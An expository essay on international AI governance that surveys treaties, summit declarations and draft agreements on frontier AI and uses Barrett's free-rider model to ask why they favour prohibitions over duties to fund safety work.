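# Why international AI agreements emphasise prohibitions over funded safety obligations

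## Prohibitions, procedural duties and duties to pay

International agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) are the treaties, declarations and informal understandings through which governments try to manage dangers that no single government can contain. They mainly concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, uses "general-purpose AI" to mean models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks, such as writing text and code or producing images.

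They sort the risks of such systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use includes cyberattacks and help with making biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models before release because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Malfunctions range from unreliability to loss of control, where a system operates outside anyone's control. Systemic risks include upheaval in the labour market, much of which a government can try to handle with its own laws. Weapons, cyberattacks and runaway systems are harder for a country to handle alone, because a model trained in one country can do damage in another. For this reason the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings of scientists, called AI safety a "global public good" in a 2024 statement from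 Venice, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* quotes at length.

### How a treaty binds a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) sets out the basic rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so calling it a "convention", "protocol" or "agreement" makes no legal difference. Negotiators settle the text and representatives sign it. If the treaty requires ratification, signing does not yet commit the state to the treaty's terms, but it does oblige the state to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state consents to be bound later, when it ratifies the treaty. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, governments use the time between signature and ratification to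 seek approval at home and pass whatever laws the treaty requires.

Even then, the treaty may not take effect immediately. It enters into force on the date or under the conditions set in its text, often a minimum number of ratifications. If the text sets neither, all the negotiating states must first consent to be bound. Once the treaty is in force, its parties must perform it in good faith, and they generally cannot use domestic law to excuse a failure to do so. A government would therefore still have a treaty duty to pay even if its parliament refused to approve the money. A treaty creates no obligations for a state outside it without that state's consent, so a government that dislikes a clause can decline to join.

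Declarations mostly lack this force. The Department of Justice Canada describes a declaration as generally non-binding, though it may carry political or moral weight. According to the United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide*, governments often choose the word to show that they are only stating aspirations, but the 1984 Joint Declaration of the United Kingdom and China on Hong Kong is a full treaty. Whether a declaration is binding therefore depends on what the parties intended, not on its title. The same test applies to the San Francisco Declaration on protecting the supply chains behind AI, which ten countries had signed by mid-November 2026, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) ("SI", for super intelligence, is VOA's term for AI). Presidents Trump and Xi reached a still looser understanding that month, that humans must always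 be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks contains it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Oral agreements can bind if the parties mean them to, but other governments have no text of this one to cite.

A framework convention is an intermediate form. As Villalobos and Maas explain in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, states first accept a treaty whose obligations are deliberately underspecified, then fill them in later through protocols. A government can join without knowing what, if anything, it will have to pay.

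### Three kinds of obligation

Suppose a group of states negotiating a treaty on frontier AI is considering three clauses: "train no model above X operations", "report every model above X", and "spend Y a year on safety research".

X is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single elementary calculation, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large model takes an enormous number of them, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the total as a key determinant of what the model can do. A limit or trigger based on this total is called a compute threshold ("compute" means processing power). Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that a threshold can also refer to the speed at which a group of chips calculates.

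A prohibition is a commitment not to do something, or not to exceed a stated limit, such as "Train no model above X". A state keeps it by making sure that nobody under its authority exceeds the limit. A procedural duty is a commitment to report, test, assess or consult, such as "Report every model above X". Here X only determines when the duty applies, so a developer may train a model at a thousand times X and its government will still be in full compliance if the model is reported. A funded obligation is a commitment to spend money or supply resources. It is a funded safety obligation if its purpose is to make AI safer, as in "Spend Y a year on safety research". Paying for tests or for verification (the means by which parties check on one another) would count too. A state cannot meet a funded obligation by doing nothing, and in the research example it must find the money again every year.

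The clauses on X have a close counterpart in a real proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, would ban training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and monitor training above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP. The commentary puts the training of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, at 3×10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, three times the proposed limit. A run of 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP would take sixteen H100s, a type of specialised AI chip, about a week, so a hobbyist would not reach that threshold by accident. The same chips would need about a hundred weeks to reach the banned level. The drafters say they would rather limit training by the capabilities of the finished system. Compute is an imperfect proxy for capabilities, since better methods can produce a more capable system with the same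 number of operations. The monitoring is partly meant to track such progress so that the thresholds can be adjusted.

### Where the money goes

The clause on Y is incomplete until it specifies who receives the money. Suppose a rich state and a poorer one agree to spend 100 million dollars a year, with 90 million from the rich state and 10 million from the poorer. If each spends its share on its own laboratories, no money crosses a border. If both pay into a common fund that happens to divide its grants equally between the two countries, laboratories in the poorer state receive 50 million, and 40 million has moved from the rich state to the poorer one. The rich state could also keep most of its share at home and pay directly for a testing centre in the poorer state. Only the common fund and the direct payment can redistribute money between countries. A duty to spend at home requires a government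 to reorder its own priorities, whereas the other two require it to give resources to foreigners or to an organisation it does not control.

Payments to a common body are either assessed or voluntary. Each member owes an assessed contribution under an agreed scale and falls into arrears if it does not pay. A voluntary contributor chooses how much to give and may stop. An agreement that only "invites" contributions to a safety fund therefore creates no funded obligation in the strict sense, even if the first year's pledges are generous.

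Payments to another state often also serve as side payments, which are money or other benefits that a state receives for joining an agreement or keeping to it. If the poorer state in the example hosts large data centres and would lose from the ban on models above X, the rich state might offer it cash or cheap access to permitted AI services. Such a payment may make the ban possible without funding any safety research.

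Much of the international discussion of money and AI concerns capacity-building rather than safety. Capacity-building means helping poorer countries gain AI skills, data and computing power, and the United Nations General Assembly passed a resolution on it in 2024. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) separates it from safety in a comparison of policy framings. The paper lists safety protocols, verification mechanisms and testing frameworks under technical safety, and training resources, development tools and the aim of equitable capacity under development infrastructure. A grant that buys a university a cluster of chips helps that country build and use AI, but may do nothing for safety. The two categories can overlap. A course that trains a poorer country's officials to test AI models belongs to both, and Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues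 point out that some safety work also advances the capabilities of the systems it is meant to make safe. The only workable way to tell the categories apart is by the purpose of the spending, although purpose can be interpreted loosely.

States' willingness to pay for AI safety also depends on what the money buys. A public good is one that nobody can be excluded from using and that one user does not use up. Blomquist and colleagues give a stable climate and the eradication of a disease as examples. They contrast these with ocean fish stocks, which are open to all but depleted by each catch, and with satellite networks, which many can use at once but whose owners can shut people out. The inputs to AI safety, which include chips, research budgets and skilled people, are scarce, and their owners can withhold them. But much of the safety they produce resembles a stable climate. If one country's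 researchers publish a reliable way to control powerful systems, every country is safer, including those that spent nothing. States are therefore tempted to free ride, which means benefiting from what others pay for without paying themselves. If enough states do so, total spending falls below what all of them would have preferred.

### Where the kinds overlap

These categories are less distinct in practice. A prohibition, for example, also costs money. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, observes that broad restrictions on AI development would forgo potential benefits, and compares this to the short-term economic sacrifice in environmental regulation. A country whose companies could have sold the services of a model above X gives up that revenue and the tax on it. The loss may well exceed any plausible Y, but it doesn't appear in any budget and no minister has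 to ask a parliament for the money.

A prohibition also needs staff and equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and verification, and found that seven included on-site inspectors. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes what a ban on training above a threshold would involve: states would move all sizeable clusters of AI chips into monitored data centres, fit the hardware with devices that detect forbidden uses and tampering, and allow international verification. If catastrophically dangerous models already existed, running them would also need monitoring, even on quite small clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a lower threshold makes enforcement more expensive because more actors are able to break the agreement. So a treaty that contains only the words "train no model above X" still requires paid staff, and if it does not specify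 who pays, the cost falls on whichever states care enough to check. Reporting also costs money, since somebody must run the tests and read the results.

A duty to pay can also be the condition of a permission, as in "train no model above X unless you spend Y on safety research". This rule prohibits a state from training above X only if it declines to pay. Finke discusses a related design, in which the parties raise the compute limit once some condition is met, for instance when a council of experts judges that research has made further development safe. His condition depends on results rather than spending, but a state that wanted the limit raised would have its own reason to fund the research.

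A government also doesn't have to accept every provision of a mixed treaty. Under the United Nations convention, a state may attach a reservation when it joins, which excludes or modifies a provision as it applies to that state, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation is incompatible with the treaty's object and purpose. Some members of a treaty with all three kinds of clause could therefore be bound by only two of them.

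Commitments should be classified by whether a clause requires members to refrain from something, follow a procedure, or pay. Cost can't separate these kinds because nearly every commitment costs something, so every prohibition would count as a funded obligation and there would be nothing to compare. A clause that requires two of these belongs in both categories. If a treaty bans an activity and a separate article obliges members to finance the inspectors, it contains a funded safety obligation, even if nobody would describe the treaty that way.

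These definitions make it possible to check whether international AI agreements emphasise prohibitions over funded safety obligations. The answer may differ between texts that governments have adopted and treaties that researchers have drafted, and an agreement can lack funded obligations without containing many prohibitions. If states do avoid duties to pay, the reason needs explaining, because a ban on frontier models could cost them far more than a research budget.

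## What AI agreements and proposals ask of states

In September 2024 the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law covers AI systems in general, not just frontier models. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the European Union had ratified the treaty, doing so on 15 May (Council of Europe, 2026).

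The Convention is therefore not yet in force. Five signatories must ratify it first, including at least three member states of the Council of Europe. The European Union's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. Four more signatories must ratify, including at least three of the fifteen that belong to the Council. The treaty then takes effect after a wait of at least three months. For example, a fifth ratification on 10 January would bring it into force on 1 May. Until the treaty is in force, a signatory that has not ratified is bound only by the general duty not to defeat its object and purpose.

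### A duty to consider bans

Article 16 of the Convention comes closest to a prohibition. Each party must "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that the party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. This duty is procedural, so a government that studies the question and decides against any ban has complied. The clause also covers uses of AI, such as a surveillance system, whereas most worries about frontier models start with their training.

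Most of the Convention's other obligations are procedural too. Parties must adopt measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI systems, and must report to a conference of the parties within two years of joining. The treaty does not cover national defence.

The Convention requires parties to address the risks created by private companies, which build most frontier models, but lets them choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the Convention's principles and obligations directly to private actors, while Ukraine has opted for "other appropriate measures". The European Union will rely on its own AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, such as certain kinds of social scoring, although the Convention does not require these bans.

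The treaty is slightly firmer on funding than on prohibitions. Article 26 requires each party to have a body that oversees compliance, and to ensure that this body has the "necessary powers, expertise and resources". Parties from outside the Council of Europe must also help to fund the conference of the parties. The treaty sets no amount for either, but the duty to resource a domestic oversight body is still a funded obligation, and overseeing the risks of AI systems is at least partly a safety purpose. The first binding treaty on AI therefore contains a weak duty to pay and no outright prohibition, which is the opposite of what one would expect if states accepted bans more readily than payments.

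### Summits and the United Nations

Summit declarations have included the leading AI powers more often than treaties have, but they are not legally binding. At Bletchley Park in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. They resolved to "support an internationally inclusive network of scientific research on frontier AI safety". This support could include funding, but the declaration does not specify an amount or who would pay, and a government could meet the commitment by letting its scientists attend meetings.

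At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the commitment most like a prohibition came from companies, not states. Sixteen AI developers promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below thresholds that each company would set. Ministers from 27 countries and the European Union agreed only to work on identifying thresholds of severe risk.

The emphasis then moved towards access. In Paris in February 2025, about sixty governments and organisations, including China, endorsed a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The United States and the United Kingdom declined. The statement's priorities included "promoting AI accessibility to reduce digital divides", which is capacity-building in the sense defined earlier. India hosted the next meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026.

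In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies to deal with non-military AI, neither of which can forbid anything. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise research in an annual report that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together to discuss the subject. The resolution imposes no limit on what states may build and no new fee for safety research. Member states do pay, through their assessed contributions, for whatever the UN spends on the two bodies from its regular budget, but no government had to make a separate promise to pay for AI safety. The proposed UN Global Fund for AI is separate and mainly concerns capacity.

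Finland's president and Norway's prime minister launched a more recent and more direct text on frontier models, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), on 21 September. It has 22 signatures, from leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign, and that the statement is not a binding regulation.

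The Call asks companies to adopt safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation. It asks governments and regional organisations to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross capability thresholds. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the statement does not outright propose a slowdown.

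One of the Call's requests would cost money. The second asks governments to ensure that countries in all regions have "access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". Trusted evaluation is safety work, and countries without their own evaluators would need to get them from elsewhere, but the leaders did not settle who would pay. The proposed institution would also need a budget, but exploring the idea does not commit anyone to funding it.

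### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China, the two countries that matter most for a limit on frontier training, had agreed on very little by late November 2026, and most of it was procedural. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they announced regular talks after their September summit in Washington. The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and expected the first meeting by November. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports the Chinese account, in which the talks and a channel for reporting AI incidents were part of an eight-point consensus. On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

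Even an incident channel between the US and China would first require each government to have a domestic system that obliges major AI companies to report serious incidents, according to Paul Triolo, a technology-policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and would probably need dedicated technical staff. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, expected them to concentrate on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Staffing the channel would cost little, and each government could cover its own share without sending the other anything.

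The meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November produced the oral understanding on human involvement in military decisions mentioned earlier. Bessent announced it the next day and called it one of the major achievements of Trump's trip, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If the two governments mean it as a commitment, it is a prohibition, because it rules out military decisions in which no human takes part. It would also go further than the position Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima in 2024, that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

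The scope of Trump and Xi's agreement on military AI is unclear. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes an interview in which Bessent referred first to "any military decisions" and then to "major military actions". The first wording would forbid a drone from selecting and destroying a single truck without human approval, while the second might allow it. It is also unclear whether an officer who approves a machine's list of a thousand targets is involved enough to satisfy the agreement. The Chinese wording is even more general. *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (Rediff, 2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi told Trump the countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control". More than a week after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026)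 reported that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes", as Frudd reports, but he did not describe either. The San Francisco Declaration on AI supply chains covers who can obtain chips and materials. Neither the declaration nor the Shenzhen result, both from November, limits the training of a model, and neither came with an announced contribution to safety research.

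### A draft treaty, article by article

Researchers' proposals look quite different. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the draft introduced earlier, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation. It would bar every party from developing superintelligence, which it defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the ban. The table below lists the restrictions in each article up to Article IX and the work that would need funding. It omits Article II, which contains only definitions.

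| Article | Restriction | Work that costs money | Payer named in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| I. Primary purpose | No development or deployment of superintelligence | Preventing it within each party's borders | None |
| III. The coalition | None | A technical body with a director-general and seven divisions | Members of the Executive Council |
| IV. Training | No training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP; no further training of existing models above 10<sup>23</sup> | Inspectors at the site, review of code and data, monitoring of runs above 10<sup>22</sup> | None |
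| V. Chip consolidation | No cluster larger than 16 H100s outside declared facilities | Finding and moving chips within 120 days; a register updated every 90 days | None |
| VI. Chip production | No sale of AI chips without authorisation; possible caps on output | Monitoring of factories and of each chip until installation | None |
| VII. Chip use | Hardware switched off if nobody can verify its use | Permanent inspection, cameras and sensors; research on better verification | Parties "will support" the research |
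| VIII. Research | No prohibited research on AI algorithms or chips | Classifying and monitoring research | None |
| IX. Checks on research | None beyond Article VIII | A domestic agency, interviews with researchers, embedded auditors | None |

Six of these eight articles contain a restriction, and all eight create work. Inspections and verification count as safety spending under the definitions used here, so the draft has more to do with paying for safety than its title suggests. But only Article III specifies who owes a contribution. The members of the Executive Council would fund the coalition's regular budget through assessed contributions, on a scale they set. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so at first those two states would fund the entire regular budget, while the other parties would pay only their domestic costs under the treaty.

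The draft gives no figure for that budget. The council needs consensus for any proactive decision, so either country could block the scale of contributions or the budget itself. The two states would have a duty to pay, but the amount would depend on their agreement.

Article V would probably be the most expensive article for national governments. Each party would have four months to locate every cluster above the limit (chips worth about 500,000 dollars at 2025 prices) and move them into facilities open to inspection, a process the treaty calls consolidation. Many owners of large data centres could keep their chips where they were, but smaller owners might have to move theirs and connect to them remotely. According to the commentary, states might have to build new data-centre capacity, and the US government could take chips by eminent domain, the power to acquire private property for public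 purposes, which would require compensating the owners. A legislature might therefore have to appropriate a very large sum for consolidation.

Article VIII also deals with funding, but it bars parties from assisting prohibited research, "including by funding" it. The commentary suggests that domestic restrictions could begin with the publication and financing of such work. The treaty would therefore reduce some research budgets.

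Article VII of the draft requires research on verification, such as methods of telling from outside whether a group of chips is training a new model or running an old one. An annex, not yet written, would set the amount of each party's support. None of the first nine articles obliges a state to pay for research on making powerful AI systems safe, although the halt is meant to last until somebody solves that problem, potentially for decades.

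The later articles would place further burdens on states. Earlier articles refer to them as covering challenge inspections and whistleblower rewards (Article X), dispute settlement (Article XI), "Protective Actions" against violators (Article XII) and model evaluations (Article XIII). The introduction concedes that the agreement would also forgo useful AI capabilities, give up the American lead and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

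### Conditional bans and public appeals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and draws on them for a softer design, a Conditional AI Safety Treaty. Developers could train models above a compute threshold only under rigorous oversight. An international network of AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would oversee audits of each model and of the developer's security and governance. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. The treaty would therefore impose a procedural duty that becomes a prohibition for developers that fail the audits.

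How much the proposal would prohibit depends on the quality of its tests. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive, and they quote the United Kingdom's institute as saying that evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Testing would also require money, because each of the three kinds of audit needs its own specialists and better tests need research. A state without a competent institute could add little to the network, so in practice membership would cost money even if the text specified no contribution.

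Their review also shows that researchers set much lower thresholds than legislators do. The European Union's AI Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and a Biden-era executive order required reports above 10<sup>26</sup>. The proposals would start regulation at thresholds from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup>, the lowest of which is one ten-thousandth of the European figure. Crossing either government's threshold brought reporting or other duties, whereas some of the proposals add a second or third threshold at which ordinary development stops. Tolga Bilge's treaty, for example, would reserve training above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for a joint international laboratory and forbid it for everyone above 2.5×10<sup>25</sup>.

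Bilge's laboratory would also do research on AI safety. Other proposals in the review include some form of international laboratory, which would need money for chips and staff. These proposals combine a ban on private or national development with a large shared expense, even where the ban gets most of the attention.

Public appeals ask states for prohibitions but leave funding aside. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people launched in September 2025, urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, "with robust enforcement mechanisms". Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that states would forbid everywhere. Enforcing them would cost money, but the appeal doesn't discuss budgets. In October 2025, the Statement on Superintelligence called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that it could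 be done safely, as well as "strong public buy-in". Neither condition obliges governments to fund the research that might produce that consensus. The Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* records a call that has since gone further, for a global moratorium on frontier AI.

### The texts side by side

The table compares the commitments themselves. "Political" means that a text carries no legal obligation.

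| Text and date | Parties or supporters | Legal force | Prohibitions | Procedural duties | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Governments** | | | | | |
| Bletchley Declaration, Nov 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Political | None | Identify shared risks, build evidence | "Support" for a research network; no sum |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Political | None for states | Work on risk thresholds | No fixed sum |
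| Council of Europe Convention, Sept 2024 | 21 signatories, one ratification | Binding once in force | None; "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" | Assess risks, report | "Resources" for oversight; non-members help fund the conference |
| Paris statement, Feb 2025 | About 60 | Political | None | Dialogue, cooperation | No fixed sum for safety |
| UN resolution, Aug 2025 | General Assembly | Creates UN bodies; does not bind states' AI policies | None | Annual scientific report, Global Dialogue | No new fee for safety research |
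| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, Sept 2026 | Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission | Political | None | Testing, "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | "Access" to evaluation; no payer |
| US–China dialogue, Sept 2026 | Two states | Political | None | Talks, incident channel | None announced |
| Shenzhen understanding, Nov 2026 | Two states | Uncertain; oral | No autonomous "major military actions" | None explained | None announced |
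| **Proposals** | | | | | |
| MIRI draft agreement, 2025 | None yet | Would bind | Superintelligence, large training runs, some research | Reports, registers, inspections | Assessed contributions; "support" for verification research |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty, 2025 | None yet | Would bind | Pause after a failed audit | Three kinds of audit | Audits by government institutes |
| AI Red Lines call, Sept 2025 | More than 200 prominent people | Appeal | Red lines, still to be negotiated | "Robust enforcement" | None |
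| Statement on Superintelligence, Oct 2025 | Tens of thousands | Appeal | Superintelligence, until conditions are met | None | None |

The premise that agreements emphasise prohibitions over funded obligations is mostly wrong for the government texts. Seven of the eight contain no prohibition on states. The eighth, the Shenzhen understanding, has no published wording and perhaps no legal force. Binding funding commitments are nearly as rare. The only clear examples are the Convention's clauses on resources and on the conference's costs, which will bind nobody until the treaty takes effect. Governments have mainly agreed to talk, assess, test and report. Scholefield and colleagues similarly describe earlier initiatives as reliant on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

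China's World AI Cooperation Organization, founded in 2026, could change the part of this result about money. Organisations with members and a secretariat often charge subscriptions, so its founding agreement is a likely place for a binding duty to pay. However, a subscription that covered offices and training courses would not be a funded safety obligation.

The premise is much closer to the truth for proposals than for agreements. All four proposals in the table would forbid something or give an authority the power to stop it, and only the MIRI draft specifies an assessed payment. But these four are among the best-known calls for restrictions, and a different selection would look less one-sided. Bilge's joint laboratory would need a budget, and the 2024 Venice statement called on governments to set up funds for safety research. The most prominent proposals seem to emphasise prohibitions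 more than the wider literature does.

The pattern also depends on how one counts provisions. Article IV of the MIRI draft would stop the AI industry's most expensive activity, while Article IX would have states set up an agency and interview researchers, but each counts as one article. Longer texts also have more clauses of every kind, so the MIRI draft looks both more prohibitive and more expensive than the shorter Statement on Superintelligence, which calls for much the same ban. Even if it doesn't mention money, a clause that obliges a state to inspect data centres may cost a hundred times more than one that obliges it to pay a subscription.

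Governments can fund AI safety work without an agreement that requires it. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada and the European Union all set up AI safety institutes or similar bodies without a treaty obliging them to. A government that pays for safety testing at home may see no reason to promise other countries that it will continue. Readers also can't tell from a missing funding clause whether negotiators discussed a payment and rejected it, or whether nobody proposed one.

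## Why states underpay for shared safety

Free riding is the usual explanation for the lack of safety funding. Blomquist and colleagues apply it to companies as well as governments. Within a country, the state can solve this problem by taxing people and spending the proceeds. No world government can tax states in the same way, as the economist Scott Barrett points out in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). Any agreement between states therefore has to be self-enforcing, meaning each member must do better by staying in than by leaving, given how the others would respond.

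### Barrett's model

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, worked out how many states such an agreement can keep as members. In the simplest version of the model, each of n identical states either contributes to a shared goal or does not. A contribution costs the contributor c and gives every state, including the contributor, a benefit of b. The model assumes that no state gains from contributing on its own (b < c), but that the world as a whole gains from every contribution (c < nb).

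The states first choose whether to join an agreement. The members then decide together whether to contribute, choosing whichever option benefits them most as a group. Each non-member decides for itself.

Non-members never contribute, since c exceeds b. Suppose that k states have joined. Each member's contribution costs c and brings the members kb between them, so they contribute only if kb is at least c, or in other words if k is at least c/b. With fewer members than that, the treaty does nothing. Let k* be the smallest whole number at or above c/b. If exactly k* states are members and one leaves, the rest no longer find it worthwhile to contribute, so the leaver loses all the benefits of the treaty and has a reason to stay. If there are more than k* members, one can leave and the others will carry on. The leaver saves c and loses only b. Membership therefore shrinks back to k*. (Barrett's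 own wording is "greater than" c/b, which makes a difference only when c/b is a whole number.)

In an example with 20 states (n = 20), each member of an agreement pays $4.5 billion (c), and each member's contribution gives every state, including outsiders, a benefit worth $1 billion (b). The stable number of members is five, the smallest whole number above c/b, which is 4.5. Each member then receives $5 billion in benefits, for a net gain of $0.5 billion, while each of the fifteen outsiders receives $5 billion and pays nothing. If one member left, the other four would each be paying $4.5 billion to receive $4 billion, so they would stop contributing and the leaver would lose its $0.5 billion net gain. A sixth state would have no reason to join, because its net gain would fall from $5 billion to $1.5 billion.

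The five contributions are worth 5 × (20 − 4.5) = 77.5 to the world. Twenty contributions would be worth 310, or 15.5 to each state. Even the free riders, who each get 5, would be much better off if every state contributed, but none of them can bring that about by joining.

The model does not determine which five states will join. Barrett compares the choice to a game of chicken, in which each state would prefer that others join but would join itself if the treaty would otherwise fail. If the states decide one after another, the first fifteen refuse, and the last five join and pay.

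A change in the cost of contributing leads to a less obvious result. The table keeps n at 20 and b at 1.

| Cost of one contribution | Stable members | Total gain with those members | Total gain if all 20 contribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2 | 37 | 370 |
| 4.5 | 5 | 77.5 | 310 |
| 10.5 | 11 | 104.5 | 190 |
| 19.5 | 20 | 10 | 10 |

Treaties attract the most members when cooperation achieves the least. When contributions are cheap, two states are enough to make the treaty worth keeping, so the other eighteen can stay out without endangering it. When contributions cost almost as much as they are worth, the treaty collapses if anyone leaves, so all twenty stay, but each gains only half a unit. Wide membership is therefore poor evidence that an agreement has overcome free riding.

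Most states stay out of the treaty in Barrett's model even though he assumes that members always keep their promises. In a version where states interact indefinitely and can punish defectors, the same b and c allow at most five states to sustain full cooperation. A treaty could use k* as its minimum number of ratifications. But most treaties attract more parties than their minimum, so Barrett suspects that such minimums usually help states coordinate and do little to deter free riders.

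Real states are not identical. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) let countries differ in how much they suffer from pollution, and found that stable coalitions, where any existed, remained very small. Other assumptions give more hopeful results. Battaglini and Harstad (2016) found that large, long-lived agreements become possible when members can choose how many years a treaty binds them. The figure of five therefore illustrates the incentive and does not predict how many governments would fund AI safety.

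### Free riding on a ban

The model does not specify what form a contribution takes. It could be 4.5 billion dollars paid into a research fund, or 4.5 billion that a state loses because its companies do not train AI models above a limit. In both cases, the other nineteen states gain the extra safety without contributing to it. A government can benefit from other states' restraint under a ban on frontier training, or from the research they fund, without joining either agreement. Free riding alone therefore cannot explain a preference for prohibitions.

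Free-riding may be an even bigger problem for prohibitions. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, considers how other countries might respond if the United States tried to reduce the danger. If it paid for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, others might just use the results. If it accepted costly limits on its own AI development, others might take more risks, especially poorer countries with more to gain from quick growth. Like a state that refuses to pay into a research fund, a state outside a ban adds nothing to the common effort, but it can also take over the business that members have given up.

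Barrett describes a similar danger in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Production could have moved to countries outside the treaty, so its members threatened to restrict trade with non-members to prevent this. They also had an advantage that negotiators on AI may lack. According to Barrett, the benefit of a ban was so large relative to its cost that every industrial country would have wanted one at home even if no other country had acted. In the model's terms, b was larger than c for those countries, so they had no free-rider problem among themselves.

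Since the model treats the two kinds of commitment alike, any difference between them must come from something it leaves out.

### Sum, weakest effort and best effort

Barrett's model adds contributions together, so one state's effort can replace another's. The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that many shared goods do not work this way. *Public good agreements under the weakest‐link technology* recounts his example of an island whose inhabitants build dykes against flooding. The sea comes in over the lowest dyke, so the weakest effort determines everyone's protection. Smallpox eradication was similar, because leaving one country out of the vaccination campaign could have undone the work of the rest. With other goods, only the best effort counts. A review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?* gives the example of a satellite navigation system, which one country can build and everyone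 can use unless the owner shuts them out.

Blomquist and colleagues apply all three types to AI safety. They treat developing shared testing standards as a sum of efforts, which needs broad participation partly because AI developers might otherwise move to countries with laxer rules. Basic safeguards and monitoring belong to the weakest-effort type, since unsafe development anywhere could endanger people everywhere. Breakthroughs in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program behaves as specified, belong to the best-effort type.

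Published research mostly resembles the best-effort case. Once one laboratory has published a reliable way to control a powerful model, a second discovery of the same method adds almost nothing. Research therefore calls for a funded obligation only on the few states with the money and scientists to do it well. The fit is imperfect because a discovery in one country often builds on work in several others.

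Safeguards on dangerous models are closer to the dykes. If nineteen states require developers to stop their models from helping terrorists make a pathogen, and the twentieth does not, terrorists will use the twentieth state's model. Every state where such a model could exist therefore needs the same duty, either to install the safeguard or not to build the model. A rich state still gains from paying for safeguards in a poor one that cannot afford them. The benefit of finished safety research also depends on the weakest effort, because a method protects nobody from a developer who ignores it.

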